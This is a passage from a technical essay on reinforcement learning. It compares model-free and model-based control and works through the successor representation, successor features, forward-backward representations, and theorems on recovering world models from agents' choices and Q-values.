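*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) gives the example of a "reward-as-cue" agent, which uses an ordinary model-free update but treats the result of the previous trial as its current state. There are four such states, because the agent was in either a or b and either won or didn't. With two actions in each state, its table has eight numbers. The agent learns to choose A after a win in a or a loss in b, and B after a win in b or a loss in a.

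This rule gives the model-based choice for all four results in the two-step task. But the agent has learned it as a habit, with the previous trial as the stimulus, and never predicts where A or B will lead.

Researchers can detect this agent by looking at earlier trials, since only the previous trial affects its choices, while a planner's values depend on several. Akam and colleagues therefore also built a "latent-state" agent, which keeps a running estimate of whether a or b currently leads to reward more often and uses a fixed rule to turn that estimate into a choice of A or B. Its choices depend on many past trials and look very similar to a planner's. Researchers could still distinguish the two by fitting competing models to their choices, but the simulations used sessions of 10,000 trials, far more data than most experiments provide.

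Even an ordinary model-free agent can produce some of the pattern in certain versions of the task. When one option is clearly better, the agent tends to value it much more highly, and choosing it makes a common transition followed by a win more likely. The agent then often repeats its choice after such trials because it already preferred that option, not because it took the transition into account. Akam and colleagues confirmed that researchers can correct for this by including a general tendency to repeat good choices in their analysis.

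Participants in the original task have little time or need to develop a sophisticated habit, because they complete only about 200 trials and learn the task's structure beforehand. The worry is more serious for animals, which usually train for much longer. To distinguish such habits from planning, experimenters can occasionally reverse the transition probabilities, so that A starts to lead mainly to b. The habit of choosing A after a win in a then stops working, while a planner that tracks the transitions can adjust. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a task of this kind.

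### Plans that look like habits

Researchers can also mistake other ways of making decisions for model-free learning. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, note that a planner will respond to devaluation only if it updates its goal, uses the right model and searches it correctly. If any of these steps fails, its behaviour can look like a habit. Someone who follows the rule "repeat after a win, switch after a loss" can also look like a model-free learner, even though the rule needs only a memory of the last trial and no learned values.

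Their deeper objection is that "model-based" and "model-free" do not name basic mechanisms. Planning requires a representation of transitions and rewards, a search, and a way to turn values into a choice, and the brain may use some of these components in model-free decisions too. For example, stress makes people's choices in the two-step task less model-based, but we cannot tell from this result alone which component stress affects. Some learners also use a model without planning. A person who knows how the outcomes of two options are related can update the stored value of the option they did not choose.

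Collins and Cockburn also question whether habits are the same thing as model-free control. People who respond to devaluation tend to look model-based in the two-step task, but researchers have had more trouble linking habits to measures of model-free control.

These are good reasons not to classify every choice as either model-based or model-free. Some methods, such as the successor representation, fit neither category well. But it is still meaningful to ask whether an agent predicted an action's consequences before choosing it, and Akam and colleagues keep the distinction for this reason. They accept that the latent-state agent has a kind of world model, but they don't count it as model-based because it does not use that model to predict the next state from an action.

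### How the claim changes between fields

In neuroscience, calling an agent "model-free" means that it acts on stored values, whereas in machine learning the term usually describes how the agent was trained. Both descriptions fit a tabular Q-learning agent, so the two meanings are easy to confuse.

Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, write that model-free learning keeps no explicit causal model of the world "and thus does not allow planning". This is a fair description of a habit controller that contains only stored values. But the conclusion does not follow for a network trained with PPO, which may have learned to plan. Mugan and colleagues themselves mention deep learning systems that show planning-like abilities after millions of trials.

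The claim that model-free learning does not store the components of a value also needs qualification. If an agent stores a value as the single number 0.75, nobody can tell from that number which future rewards the agent expected. But a neural network that outputs 0.75 may have computed it from thousands of internal activations, some of which could represent the expected outcomes separately.

If researchers found that a network trained with PPO predicts the results of several moves before it acts, a neuroscientist could reasonably call its decisions model-based, even though PPO would still be a model-free algorithm. Confusion arises only when someone uses one description as evidence for the other.

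### Why stored responses might be the default

Someone could accept all of this and still expect networks trained by model-free algorithms to rely on stored responses. The neuroscientists' account of caching suggests a good argument for this.

When reward is the only training signal, two networks that output the same Q-values have the same training error, even if only one of them represents where each action leads. Training therefore encourages a network to store dynamics only indirectly, when doing so improves its values or actions. Planning also uses capacity and takes several steps of computation, while a stored response can be produced in one. It is therefore reasonable to expect stored responses unless there is specific evidence of planning.

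The two-step task supports this argument. In simulations of the original task by Akam and colleagues, a well-tuned model-free agent won on 55.8% of trials and a model-based agent on 55.7%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) also found that planning brings no advantage in this task. Training a network on it with reward alone would therefore not favor planning.

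Akam and colleagues then made the task more predictable. Common transitions happened 80% of the time, and one state gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, with these probabilities swapping every 50 trials. Planning now helped, and the planner won on 64.9% of trials while the ordinary model-free agent won on 59.4%. But the latent-state agent did about as well as the planner by using a better summary of the past instead of planning.

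The conditions of deep reinforcement learning also seem to favour stored responses. Networks often train for millions of trials in an environment whose rules stay the same, and Daw, Niv and Dayan would expect caching to do well with so much stable experience. The comparison is limited because their account assumes a brain that already has both a caching controller and a planning controller. A network usually starts with neither, so training would have to produce a planner before it could compete with caching.

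The argument is weak because training can favour planning indirectly, even if it does not do so directly. For example, a network might be trained in a maze with 30 one-way doors whose directions change at the start of every episode, and it can see which way each door points. The maze has more than a billion possible layouts, so the network cannot memorise a response for each. To do well in new layouts, it needs a procedure that uses the directions of the doors, and tracing possible routes is an obvious candidate. Training on reward alone would favour such a procedure if the network found one.

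There is therefore most reason to expect stored responses in small environments where the same situations recur, and much less reason in large, varied ones. This expectation can also be wrong for a particular network. Recurrent networks trained on reward alone have shown the model-based pattern in the two-step task, but the latent-state agent shows it too, so the pattern is not enough to conclude that these networks plan.

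## The view that the categories form a range

The caching controller of Daw, Niv and Dayan stores a single number for pressing the lever, and their tree-search controller stores what each action leads to. An agent could instead store how often it expects to visit each place, but not the individual steps that take it there. Jensen calls methods of this kind "intermediate", and they are the main evidence for the view that model-free and model-based are two ends of a range.

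The best-known example is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For a fixed policy, it is a table M with a row and a column for each state. The entry M(s,j) is the expected discounted number of visits to state j by an agent that starts in state s and follows the policy. A visit at the start counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, and a visit two steps later as γ².

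### Deriving the successor representation

Averaging the transition model over the policy's actions gives the probability of moving from one state to another in a single step:

P(s′|s) = Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a)

These probabilities form a square matrix P, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Multiplying P by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, P³ gives them for three, and so on. At step zero the agent is still where it started, which corresponds to the identity matrix I. Adding up all steps with their discounts gives

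M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

Multiplying both sides by γP turns the right-hand side into γP + γ²P² + …, which is M without its first term. So γPM = M − I, which rearranges to (I − γP)M = I, and therefore

M = (I − γP)⁻¹

If r lists the expected reward in each state, the value of a state is the number of discounted visits to every state, multiplied by the reward there and added up:

V = Mr

For example, take a chain of three states in which the agent moves from 1 to 2 to 3 and the episode then ends. With γ = 0.9, M looks like this:

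| Starting state | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 | Visits to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A reward of 10 in state 3 gives state 1 a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If that reward disappears and a reward of 5 appears in state 2, the value of state 1 becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 as soon as the agent knows the new rewards. An agent that had stored only the value 8.1 would have to walk through the chain again to correct it.

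### Learning M from samples

Anyone who knows P can calculate M, but an agent can also learn M with a temporal-difference update, the same kind of rule that model-free algorithms use to learn values. After moving from s to s′, it updates the whole row for s, one entry for every state j:

M(s,j) ← M(s,j) + η [ 1(s=j) + γM(s′,j) − M(s,j) ]

The term 1(s=j) equals 1 if s is state j and 0 otherwise. It takes the place of the reward in an update for V. Each column j of M is therefore an ordinary value function for a hypothetical task whose reward is 1 in state j and 0 elsewhere.

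Suppose all entries start at 0 and η is 1. The rows for the chain then develop as follows:

| After run | Row for state 1 | Row for state 2 | Row for state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.9 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 0, 1, 0.9 | 0, 0, 1 |

The table is correct after three runs, and the agent never estimated P. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2020), in *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation*, compare this rule with the model-based alternative, which computes M from an estimate of P. They write that one can see the successor representation as "implicitly estimating the transition dynamics".

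### New rewards, new routes and new policies

Now suppose state 1 leads straight to state 3. A reward of 10 in state 3 is then worth 9 from state 1, but the old M still gives 8.1. The error is larger for the reward of 5 in state 2. The old M gives 4.5, but the true value is 0 because the agent no longer passes through state 2.

A model-based agent would make the same mistakes until it noticed the new transition, but the two agents differ after that. If we add a state 0 that leads to state 1, and the agent experiences the new move from 1 to 3 without visiting state 0, one update with η = 1 corrects the row for state 1 but leaves the row for state 0 unchanged. The agent still values state 0 at 7.29, although the reward of 10 in state 3 makes it worth 8.1. A model-based agent changes one row of P, recalculates, and gets both states right.

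In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017), Russek, Momennejad and colleagues simulated both kinds of change in mazes based on Tolman's experiments. In the first test, an agent explored a maze at random while learning M. The researchers then repeatedly placed it at a rewarded spot, without letting it walk there. When they put the agent back at the start, its values already pointed along the shortest path. Ordinary temporal-difference learning failed this test, even with a model that let the agent look one step ahead.

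In the second test, the agent learned a route to a reward. The researchers then blocked the route and placed the agent next to the barrier, where it learned that it could not get through. But back at the start, it still headed for the barrier, because the rows for the earlier states had not changed.

The first result affects how we should read devaluation experiments. When a rat that has learned M no longer wants a food, it can stop pressing the lever for it by combining its stored expectations with the food's new value, without simulating what pressing will do. Sensitivity to devaluation therefore rules out a habit that stores one value per action, but it doesn't show that the rat searched through possible futures. Jensen reports that people in a simple sequential task adapted more readily to changed rewards than to changed transitions, as they would if they relied on something like M. Russek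 and colleagues doubt that M learned in this way could account for all planning in animals, since there is also some evidence that animals can find detours.

M is also limited because it describes only one policy. In one of Jensen's simulations, an agent had learned to turn right at the start of a maze. A large reward then appeared in the bottom left corner, which the old policy rarely reached even after a left turn. The recalculated values hardly reflected the new reward, and the agent kept turning right.

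Russek and colleagues tested two variants that go further. One learns the one-step transitions and recomputes M from them before each decision, assuming that the agent will keep to its past policy. The other stores past transitions and replays them to update a version of M that has a row for every state-action pair. During replay, it assumes that the agent will take the best next action given the current rewards. The results were:

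| Method | New reward | New barrier | New reward that requires a different policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary temporal-difference learning | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| M learned from samples | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| M recomputed from learned transitions | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| M updated with enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Full model-based planning | Passes | Passes | Passes |

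Without enough replay, the agent in the fourth row does no better than the one in the second.

The table seems to support a range from ordinary model-free learning to full planning, though a method's position on it does not depend simply on whether it has a transition model. The method in the third row explicitly learns one but fails a test that the method in the fourth row passes using only stored past transitions.

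### Recovering the transitions from M

The agent that learned M from samples did not fail the barrier test because it lacked information about the maze. Since (I − γP)M = I, the matrix I − γP is the inverse of M, and so

P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ

For the three-state chain, the rows of M⁻¹ are (1, −0.9, 0), (0, 1, −0.9) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting them from the rows of I and dividing by 0.9 gives the transition probabilities (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 3, and the episode ends after state 3. M, which was learned with a model-free update, therefore contains the policy's one-step dynamics in another form.

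An agent could use this to solve the barrier problem by inverting M to get P, correcting the one transition that had changed, and inverting again to get the new M. The temporal-difference rule doesn't perform these steps, so an agent that learns with it never uses P as a model, although P could be recovered from M. The agent uses M itself every time it computes a value.

The matrix P recovered in this way is an average over the policy's actions, so it does not reveal where each action leads. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, show how to recover that as well. Let Mₐ be the table of expected visits for an agent that first takes action a and then follows the policy, and let Pₐ contain the transition probabilities for action a. Then Mₐ = I + γPₐM, and so

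Pₐ = (Mₐ − I)M⁻¹/γ

An agent without a one-step model needs something like Mₐ anyway, because M alone gives the values of states but does not tell the agent which action to choose. If the agent has learned Mₐ for every action, these tables contain the complete transition model.

The calculation is exact only once learning has finished. After the second run in the chain, the row for state 1 is (1, 0.9, 0), so the formula gives a probability of −0.9 for moving from 1 to 3. Recovering dynamics from ordinary Q-values is harder because they describe only one reward, while M has a column for a reward in every state.

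### Successor features

Storing Mₐ for every action takes S²A numbers, as many as the transition model itself. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by predicting features of what happens and not visits to individual states. The features φ(s,a,s′) are a short list of numbers that describes a transition, such as whether the agent picked up an apple and whether it picked up a bottle of water. The method assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features:

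r(s,a,s′) = φ(s,a,s′) · w

The weights w state how much each feature is worth. Successor features, ψ(s,a), are the expected discounted sums of the features if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Because the weights are the same at every step, they can move outside the sum:

Q(s,a) = E[ φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + … ] = ψ(s,a) · w

When the prices of apples and water change, the agent needs only the new w to re-evaluate its policy. Successor features also satisfy a Bellman equation, with features in place of rewards, so any method for learning values can be used to learn them.

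The best argument for the range view comes from varying the number of features. If the only feature is the reward, ψ is the Q-function. If there is a separate feature for every possible transition, ψ counts how often the agent will make each transition, and it works for any reward. A designer can also choose ten features, or a thousand, and get something between these two cases.

Many rewards cannot be expressed with a short list of features. Features for apples and water can express any pair of reward values for the two, but not a task that rewards an apple only if the agent already has water. Barreto and colleagues point out that the assumption is not restrictive in principle, because the features can always include the reward itself. But this only helps if the designer knows the reward before the agent learns ψ.

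### Combining old policies

New weights allow the agent to evaluate its old policies on a new task, but none of those policies may suit it. Barreto and colleagues therefore add generalised policy improvement. The agent looks at the value of each action under every policy it has learned, and picks the action with the highest value under any of them:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s,a)

An agent starts with an apple two squares to its left and a bottle of water three squares to its right. It has already learned two policies, one that fetches the apple and stops and one that fetches the water and stops. A new task gives a reward of 1 for each item, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. From the start, the apple policy is worth 0.9 and the water policy 0.81, so the agent goes left. Once it has the apple, the apple policy is worth 0 and the water policy 0.66, so it turns round and fetches the water. Its return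 is about 1.43, more than either old policy would have earned, and it did not have to learn a new policy or search through sequences of moves.

Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every old policy in every state. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the combined policy falls short of the best old one by at most 2ε/(1−γ), which is 20ε when γ is 0.9. A second theorem limits how far the combined policy can fall short of the best possible one. This bound grows with the distance between the new weights and the closest weights for which the agent already has an optimal policy, so it is useful mainly for tasks that resemble an old one.

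In the first experiment, an agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones on its way through four rooms. The rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of another method that reuses old policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. Versions of the successor-feature agent that learned their features from the first 20 tasks also did well.

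In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 targets and improved on 8 others that it had never trained on. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the designers had given the agent the distances to all 12 targets as features, including the 8 used for testing.

### Many policies at once

Generalised policy improvement can only combine policies that the agent has already learned. Researchers now also train behavioural foundation models, which learn from data without rewards and are meant to produce a good policy for a new reward with no further training. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design. A network receives a list of numbers, z, that encodes the task. Its policy and successor features both depend on z, so it covers a family of policies.

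Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, are one way to build such a system. They split the table of expected visits into two parts:

M(s,a,s⁺) ≈ F(s,a,z) · B(s⁺)

The forward part F summarises where an action leads if the agent then follows the policy for z. The backward part B summarises a state s⁺ as a destination. When a new reward arrives, the system multiplies B(s⁺) by the reward in s⁺ and adds up the results over many states. The sum is the new z. Because a value is the number of expected visits multiplied by the rewards, the value of an action is then simply

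Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z) · z

and the policy picks actions for which this number is high.

The split saves a lot of space. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and lists of 50 numbers, F and B together need 550,000 numbers for one policy, while a full table of visits for every action needs 10 million. As with other successor features, the system can find near-optimal policies only for rewards that its features can express, so its results depend heavily on how it learns those features.

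Jajoo and colleagues argue that learning features from expected visits is often difficult because the update needs predictions for the actions that the new policies would choose, and a fixed dataset may not contain those actions. They instead trained features so that the current features and an action predict the next state's features, and learned successor features on top. This training alone made the features of different states increasingly similar, which reduced the set of rewards they could express. In the extreme case, features that are always zero can be predicted perfectly but are useless. Adding a penalty that kept the features distinct prevented this. The resulting agents matched or outperformed those from more complicated methods, and they still worked when the data covered little of the environment, where earlier methods did badly.

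Forward-backward representations are hard to place on a single scale from model-free to model-based. A full table M can evaluate one policy for any reward, while a forward-backward representation covers many policies but only some rewards. Neither is closer to a full transition model in every respect. The categories seem to form several ranges, one for which rewards an agent can handle, one for which policies, and one for how easily it can adjust when the environment changes.

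### Which side of the line these methods fall on

Russek and colleagues write that learning M by temporal differences is "arguably not really model-free", since M is a kind of long-run transition model. Sutton and Barto's broad definition of a model supports this view, because an agent can use a table of expected visits for each action to predict the results of its actions.

Lehnert and Littman connect successor features to both model-free and model-based learning. They prove that if the reward is linear in the features, learning successor features with a linear function produces the same sequence of value estimates as ordinary linear temporal-difference learning, provided both start from matching estimates and see the same experience. In the three-state chain, with a reward of 10 in state 3, the successive rows of M for state 1 give it values of 0, 0 and 8.1 after the three runs. An ordinary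 update for V with η = 1 gives the same three values. As long as the reward stays the same, the agent gains nothing by learning M.

The connection to model-based learning also requires features that can predict their own successor features, using a separate linear function for each action. Lehnert and Littman train such features. If these predictions are accurate, one can convert them into a one-step model of how the features change, much as one can convert Mₐ into Pₐ. That model predicts the expected rewards for any sequence of actions, even though the successor features describe an agent that acts at random.

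The features were tested by training them in one maze and reusing them in another with different barriers and goals. An agent with these features often found a good policy with less data than a model-based agent that had to learn a table of transitions from scratch. Features trained to predict the first maze's Q-values almost never led to a good policy in the second.

The approach has limits. In another test, the agent had to open a lock with three dials, one of which was broken and spun at random. The features it learned left out the broken dial, which helped it learn faster on a second lock with a new combination and the same broken dial. But when a different dial was broken, the agent did worse than one without learned features.

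Defenders of the first view can reasonably reply that what an agent predicts may fall on a range, but the algorithm that learns the predictions still has a definite label. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review of these methods, supports this reply. It lists temporal-difference updates for Q-values, the successor representation and successor features, which all have the same form and differ only in the quantity that the agent adds up over time. On this account, M is an unusual target that a model-free algorithm can learn from samples or a model-based algorithm can compute from estimated transitions.

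This reply is mostly right. Unlike the idea of a range, it also explains why two agents with identical tables M can react differently to a new barrier. They differ because only one of them has a separate estimate of P that it can correct.

But the label is only as precise as its definition. The memory definition of Strehl and colleagues separates two methods that use the same update rule. Learning Mₐ for every action is not model-free because it takes S²A numbers, while learning ten successor features is model-free because it takes only 10SA.

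Defining a model-free algorithm as one that builds no explicit transition model is also open to dispute. A table of the logarithms of all transition probabilities would surely count as an explicit model, and someone could argue that M is likewise just P in a different notation. But each logarithm gives one probability by itself, while recovering even one entry of P from M generally requires all of M, and gives meaningless values if learning has not finished. This difference seems a good enough reason to keep calling the algorithm model-free, though where to set the boundary is a choice.

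Those who think the categories form a range are right that the label "model-free" leaves out something important. An algorithm that learns one value per state and an algorithm that learns M can both be model-free. After training on the three-state chain with a reward of 10 in state 3, both agents value state 1 at 8.1. If they are then told that the reward is now 5 and in state 2, the agent that learned M immediately changes its estimate to 4.5, while the other agent's estimate stays at 8.1.

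## The view that capable agents encode a model however they were trained

An observer can recover transition probabilities from the successor representation because it contains a value for a reward placed in each state. Most agents don't learn such a complete set of values. According to the fourth view of the label, capable agents still encode a model, because an agent can't do well at many different tasks in an environment without learning something about how the environment works. If that is right, model-free training can produce a model even if nobody intended it to.

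The view rests mainly on theorems. Some recover the dynamics from an agent's choices, and others from its Q-values.

### Choices under changed conditions

Richens and Everitt proved an early result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Their agent makes a single decision in an environment of variables that influence one another. An experimenter changes some of the variables, tells the agent what changed, and observes how its decision changes.

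Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates the method with a choice between two medical treatments. In a simplified version, treatment A cures every patient of one type and nobody else, while treatment B cures an unknown fraction x of all patients. The experimenter sets α, the proportion of patients who are of the type A cures. An agent that maximises cures will switch from B to A when α passes x. If it switches at α = 0.6, the experimenter learns, without treating anyone, that B cures 60% of patients.

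Richens and Everitt showed that, in almost all environments of this kind, enough such tests recover every cause and effect that bears on the agent's success. The recovery is exact if the agent's decisions are optimal and approximate if they are nearly optimal. But the result holds only if the agent responds well to a very large set of changes. The proof also excludes most of reinforcement learning, because it assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the variables that determine the outcome, which leaves no chain of consequences to think through.

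*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, an online commentary, objects that real agents have to notice changes through their own senses, whereas the paper's agent is told about them. One of the paper's authors replied in a comment that adapting to a change is strictly harder if nobody announces it. An agent that adapts without being told must therefore know at least as much. This seems a good answer to that objection.

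### Choices between goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that take many actions in a row. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal as input, and chooses its actions without randomness.

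In a simple goal, the agent has to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of sub-goals, as in "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and the number of sub-goals is its depth. Goals can also include alternatives, as in "repair the machine or find an engineer".

The theorem measures competence with a failure rate δ. An agent with δ = 0.5 achieves each goal with at least half the probability of the best possible agent. If an agent has failure rate δ on all goals up to depth n, its policy determines an estimate of every transition probability P, and the error of that estimate is at most

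√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between pairs of incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can push a stuck door, which opens with probability p, and can always return to the closed door to push again. To learn p, an observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left now and then have the door open on at most k of the next ten pushes, or turn right now and then have it open on more than k. The first turn doesn't affect the door, but it commits the robot to one of the alternatives.

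If p is 0.7, the chances of success are:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The observer raises k one step at a time and records only the robot's first turn at each value. An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 7. The algorithm subtracts a half from 7 and divides by the 10 pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.65. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition model.

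The estimate is less precise for a less competent robot. With δ = 0.5, the robot may already turn left at k = 6, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. Or it may still turn right at k = 7, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62. The switch could come at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

More pushes make the estimate more precise. Each push adds two sub-goals, so fifty pushes and the first turn make a goal of depth 101. For P = 0.5, the theorem then limits the error to about 0.07 if δ = 0 and to 0.1 if δ = 0.5. Even an agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible one has to meet the limit of 0.07 if its goals have a depth of 10,001.

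The theorem requires an agent to know much less about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error limit at depth 101 and δ = 0 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so an agent could satisfy the theorem's conditions while treating such an event as impossible.

### Why immediate goals reveal so little

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals (goals that the next state must satisfy). A second theorem in the same paper shows that a better proof could not remove this exception, because even if such an agent is optimal for every immediate goal, its choices do not narrow the range of possible values for any individual transition probability.

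Suppose the robot's goal is to have the door open at the next step. It can push or pull the door, and it pushes. The observer can infer that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling, but the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.02 and 0.01, or the same for both actions. The robot only needs a ranking of the actions for each goal, and a ranking is compatible with any value for a single probability.

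Goals with repeated attempts let the observer measure p. "More than six openings in ten pushes" is a good bet only if p is high enough, and the observer can find out how high by varying the six. The result therefore depends on the agent planning over several steps, or at least behaving as well as if it had planned.

### How much competence the theorem needs

The theorem is stated for an agent that can handle every goal up to depth n, which no real agent can. The proof needs far fewer goals, about n either-or goals for each transition. Still, Letcher and colleagues put the total at n times S²A, the size of a full transition model with S states and A actions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions would require 202,000 goals at a depth of 101.

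An agent is also unlikely to be equally good at every goal. If it is 99% as likely as the best possible agent to complete each sub-goal, it is only about 37% as likely to complete a sequence of a hundred. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. It proves that for any such agent that is imperfect, and any failure rate below 1, there is a deep enough goal on which the agent does worse than that rate allows. These agents can't remember which sub-goals they have completed, so their failure on long sequences is not surprising. But the broader criticism is fair, because a single transition that an agent knows poorly can break a guarantee that has to hold for every goal, even if the agent knows the rest of the environment well.

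Lu and colleagues give a separate guarantee for each transition. If an agent does well on goals that isolate one transition, that transition's probability can be estimated from the agent's choices. When δ is small, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. In a maze with 625 squares, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on transitions that passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch a pen and paper on transitions that failed. Deciding which transitions pass requires their true probabilities, or good estimates of them, so the test can only check an agent's knowledge of dynamics the observer already knows.

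They also prove that an incompetent agent's behaviour is not enough to recover the environment's dynamics. If an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would count as good. A robot that never uses a door might be a poor planner, or it might be acting sensibly on the belief that the door is locked. An observer who assumes the robot is competent will conclude the door is locked, whether or not it is.

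In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism by testing agents that failed completely on some goals but had a low failure rate on average. The environment had 20 states, 5 actions and randomly generated dynamics. A simplified version of the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well, with an average error of 0.03 for the most experienced agents. Deeper goals hardly helped for agents with only 500 steps of experience, presumably because these agents were themselves wrong about the dynamics. The error fell only from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600.

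These agents were model-based, however. Each estimated the transition probabilities from random exploration and planned with its estimates. The experiment shows that the algorithm can extract a model from agents designed to use one. It does not test whether model-free training produces agents competent enough for the theorem to apply. The agents in the maze experiment also planned with explicit models.

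The assumption that the agent never acts at random also matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments the agent only partly observes, but only for failure rates below one half. The door example shows why. A robot that chooses its first turn by flipping a coin, and then does its best, succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever k is. The best possible robot succeeds with probability at most 1, so the coin-flipping robot's failure rate on these goals is at most 0.5. Yet its first turn contains no information about the door. The claim that even very unreliable agents must encode an accurate model therefore holds only for agents that don't randomise.

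Finally, most reinforcement learning agents train on one reward and do not take goals as input, so an observer cannot ask them to choose between "at most six openings" and "more than six". *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that a policy that is optimal for a single reward contains only part of the information about its environment. For example, an agent that always takes the same corridor to the exit can be optimal without its policy depending on what is behind the other doors.

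### Value equivalence

Letcher and colleagues start from Q-values, which contain more information than choices do. The choice to push the door shows only that pushing has the higher value, while the Q-values also show how much higher. But different environments can still produce the same Q-values. Two transition models are value equivalent if they give the same values for all the rewards and policies under consideration.

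To see when this happens, take one state and one action. Let P be the list of probabilities for each possible next state, and let Q be the list of the action's Q-values, one for each goal the agent has trained on. M is a table with a row for each goal and a column for each next state. Each entry is the reward for arriving in that state plus the discounted value of continuing from there. The Bellman equation then becomes

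MP = Q

This M reduces to the successor representation, with rows and columns swapped, if the agent follows one fixed policy and each goal rewards a different state. In that special case, solving this equation means inverting the successor representation.

An observer who knows the agent's Q-values, policy and rewards can work out M, so only P is unknown. Suppose there are three possible next states, and their entries in M are:

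| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Goal two | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If the environment is deterministic, a Q-value of 0.9 for goal one leaves states 1 and 2 as candidates, like the two squares on either side of the reward in the corridor. A Q-value of 0.7 for goal two then leaves only state 2.

The same table works for random transitions. Suppose the Q-values are 0.8 for goal one and 0.5 for goal two. The first Q-value implies that state 3 has a probability of 0.25, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, but the remaining 0.75 could be split between states 1 and 2 in any way. The second Q-value implies that the split is 0.3 for state 1 and 0.45 for state 2.

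### P-learning

Letcher and colleagues call their method for finding P from Q-values P-learning. Q-learning treats the environment as fixed and adjusts the Q-values until they satisfy the Bellman equation. P-learning treats the Q-values as fixed and adjusts a guess about the environment until it satisfies the same equation. When the probabilities are in a table, the update for each state and action is

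P ← P − α Mᵀ(MP − Q)

where α is a step size and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The term in brackets is the difference between the Q-values that the current guess implies and the ones the agent has. For large or continuous environments, a neural network takes the place of the table.

If M has full rank, which requires at least as many goals as states, the update converges to the same answer from any starting guess, and that answer is the true P if the Q-values are exact. Without full rank, the answer can depend on the starting guess. In the example with Q-values of 0.9 and 0.7, starting from a probability of one third for each state leads to about 0.12, 0.56 and 0.56. These numbers reproduce both Q-values, but they add up to more than 1, so they are not valid probabilities. A variant of the update replaces each guess with the nearest valid set of probabilities, and in this example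 it correctly gives state 2 a probability of 1.

An easier method works when the environment is deterministic and has finitely many states. The observer compares the action's Q-values, 0.9 and 0.7, with each column of M and picks the column that matches best.

### How many goals are enough

With S states and A actions, arbitrary random transitions are described by S²A probabilities. A single goal provides only SA Q-values, which are too few to determine those probabilities, while S goals provide as many values as there are probabilities. Deterministic transitions are described by only SA next states, so one goal can be enough.

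Letcher and colleagues prove the following conditions, each of which is sufficient if the Q-values are exact:

| Environment | Goals that determine the dynamics |
|---|---|
| Finite and deterministic | One, for almost any reward function |
| Finite, with at most N possible next states for each action | N − 1 if the observer knows which states are possible, otherwise 2N − 1, for almost any reward functions |
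| Finite, with any random transitions | As many as there are states, for almost any reward functions |
| Continuous and deterministic | A large but finite number if rewards fall off smoothly with distance, or goals covering the whole space if rewards are all-or-nothing |
| Continuous and random | A whole region of goals with smooth rewards, or full coverage with all-or-nothing rewards, and only if the agent follows the same policy for every goal |

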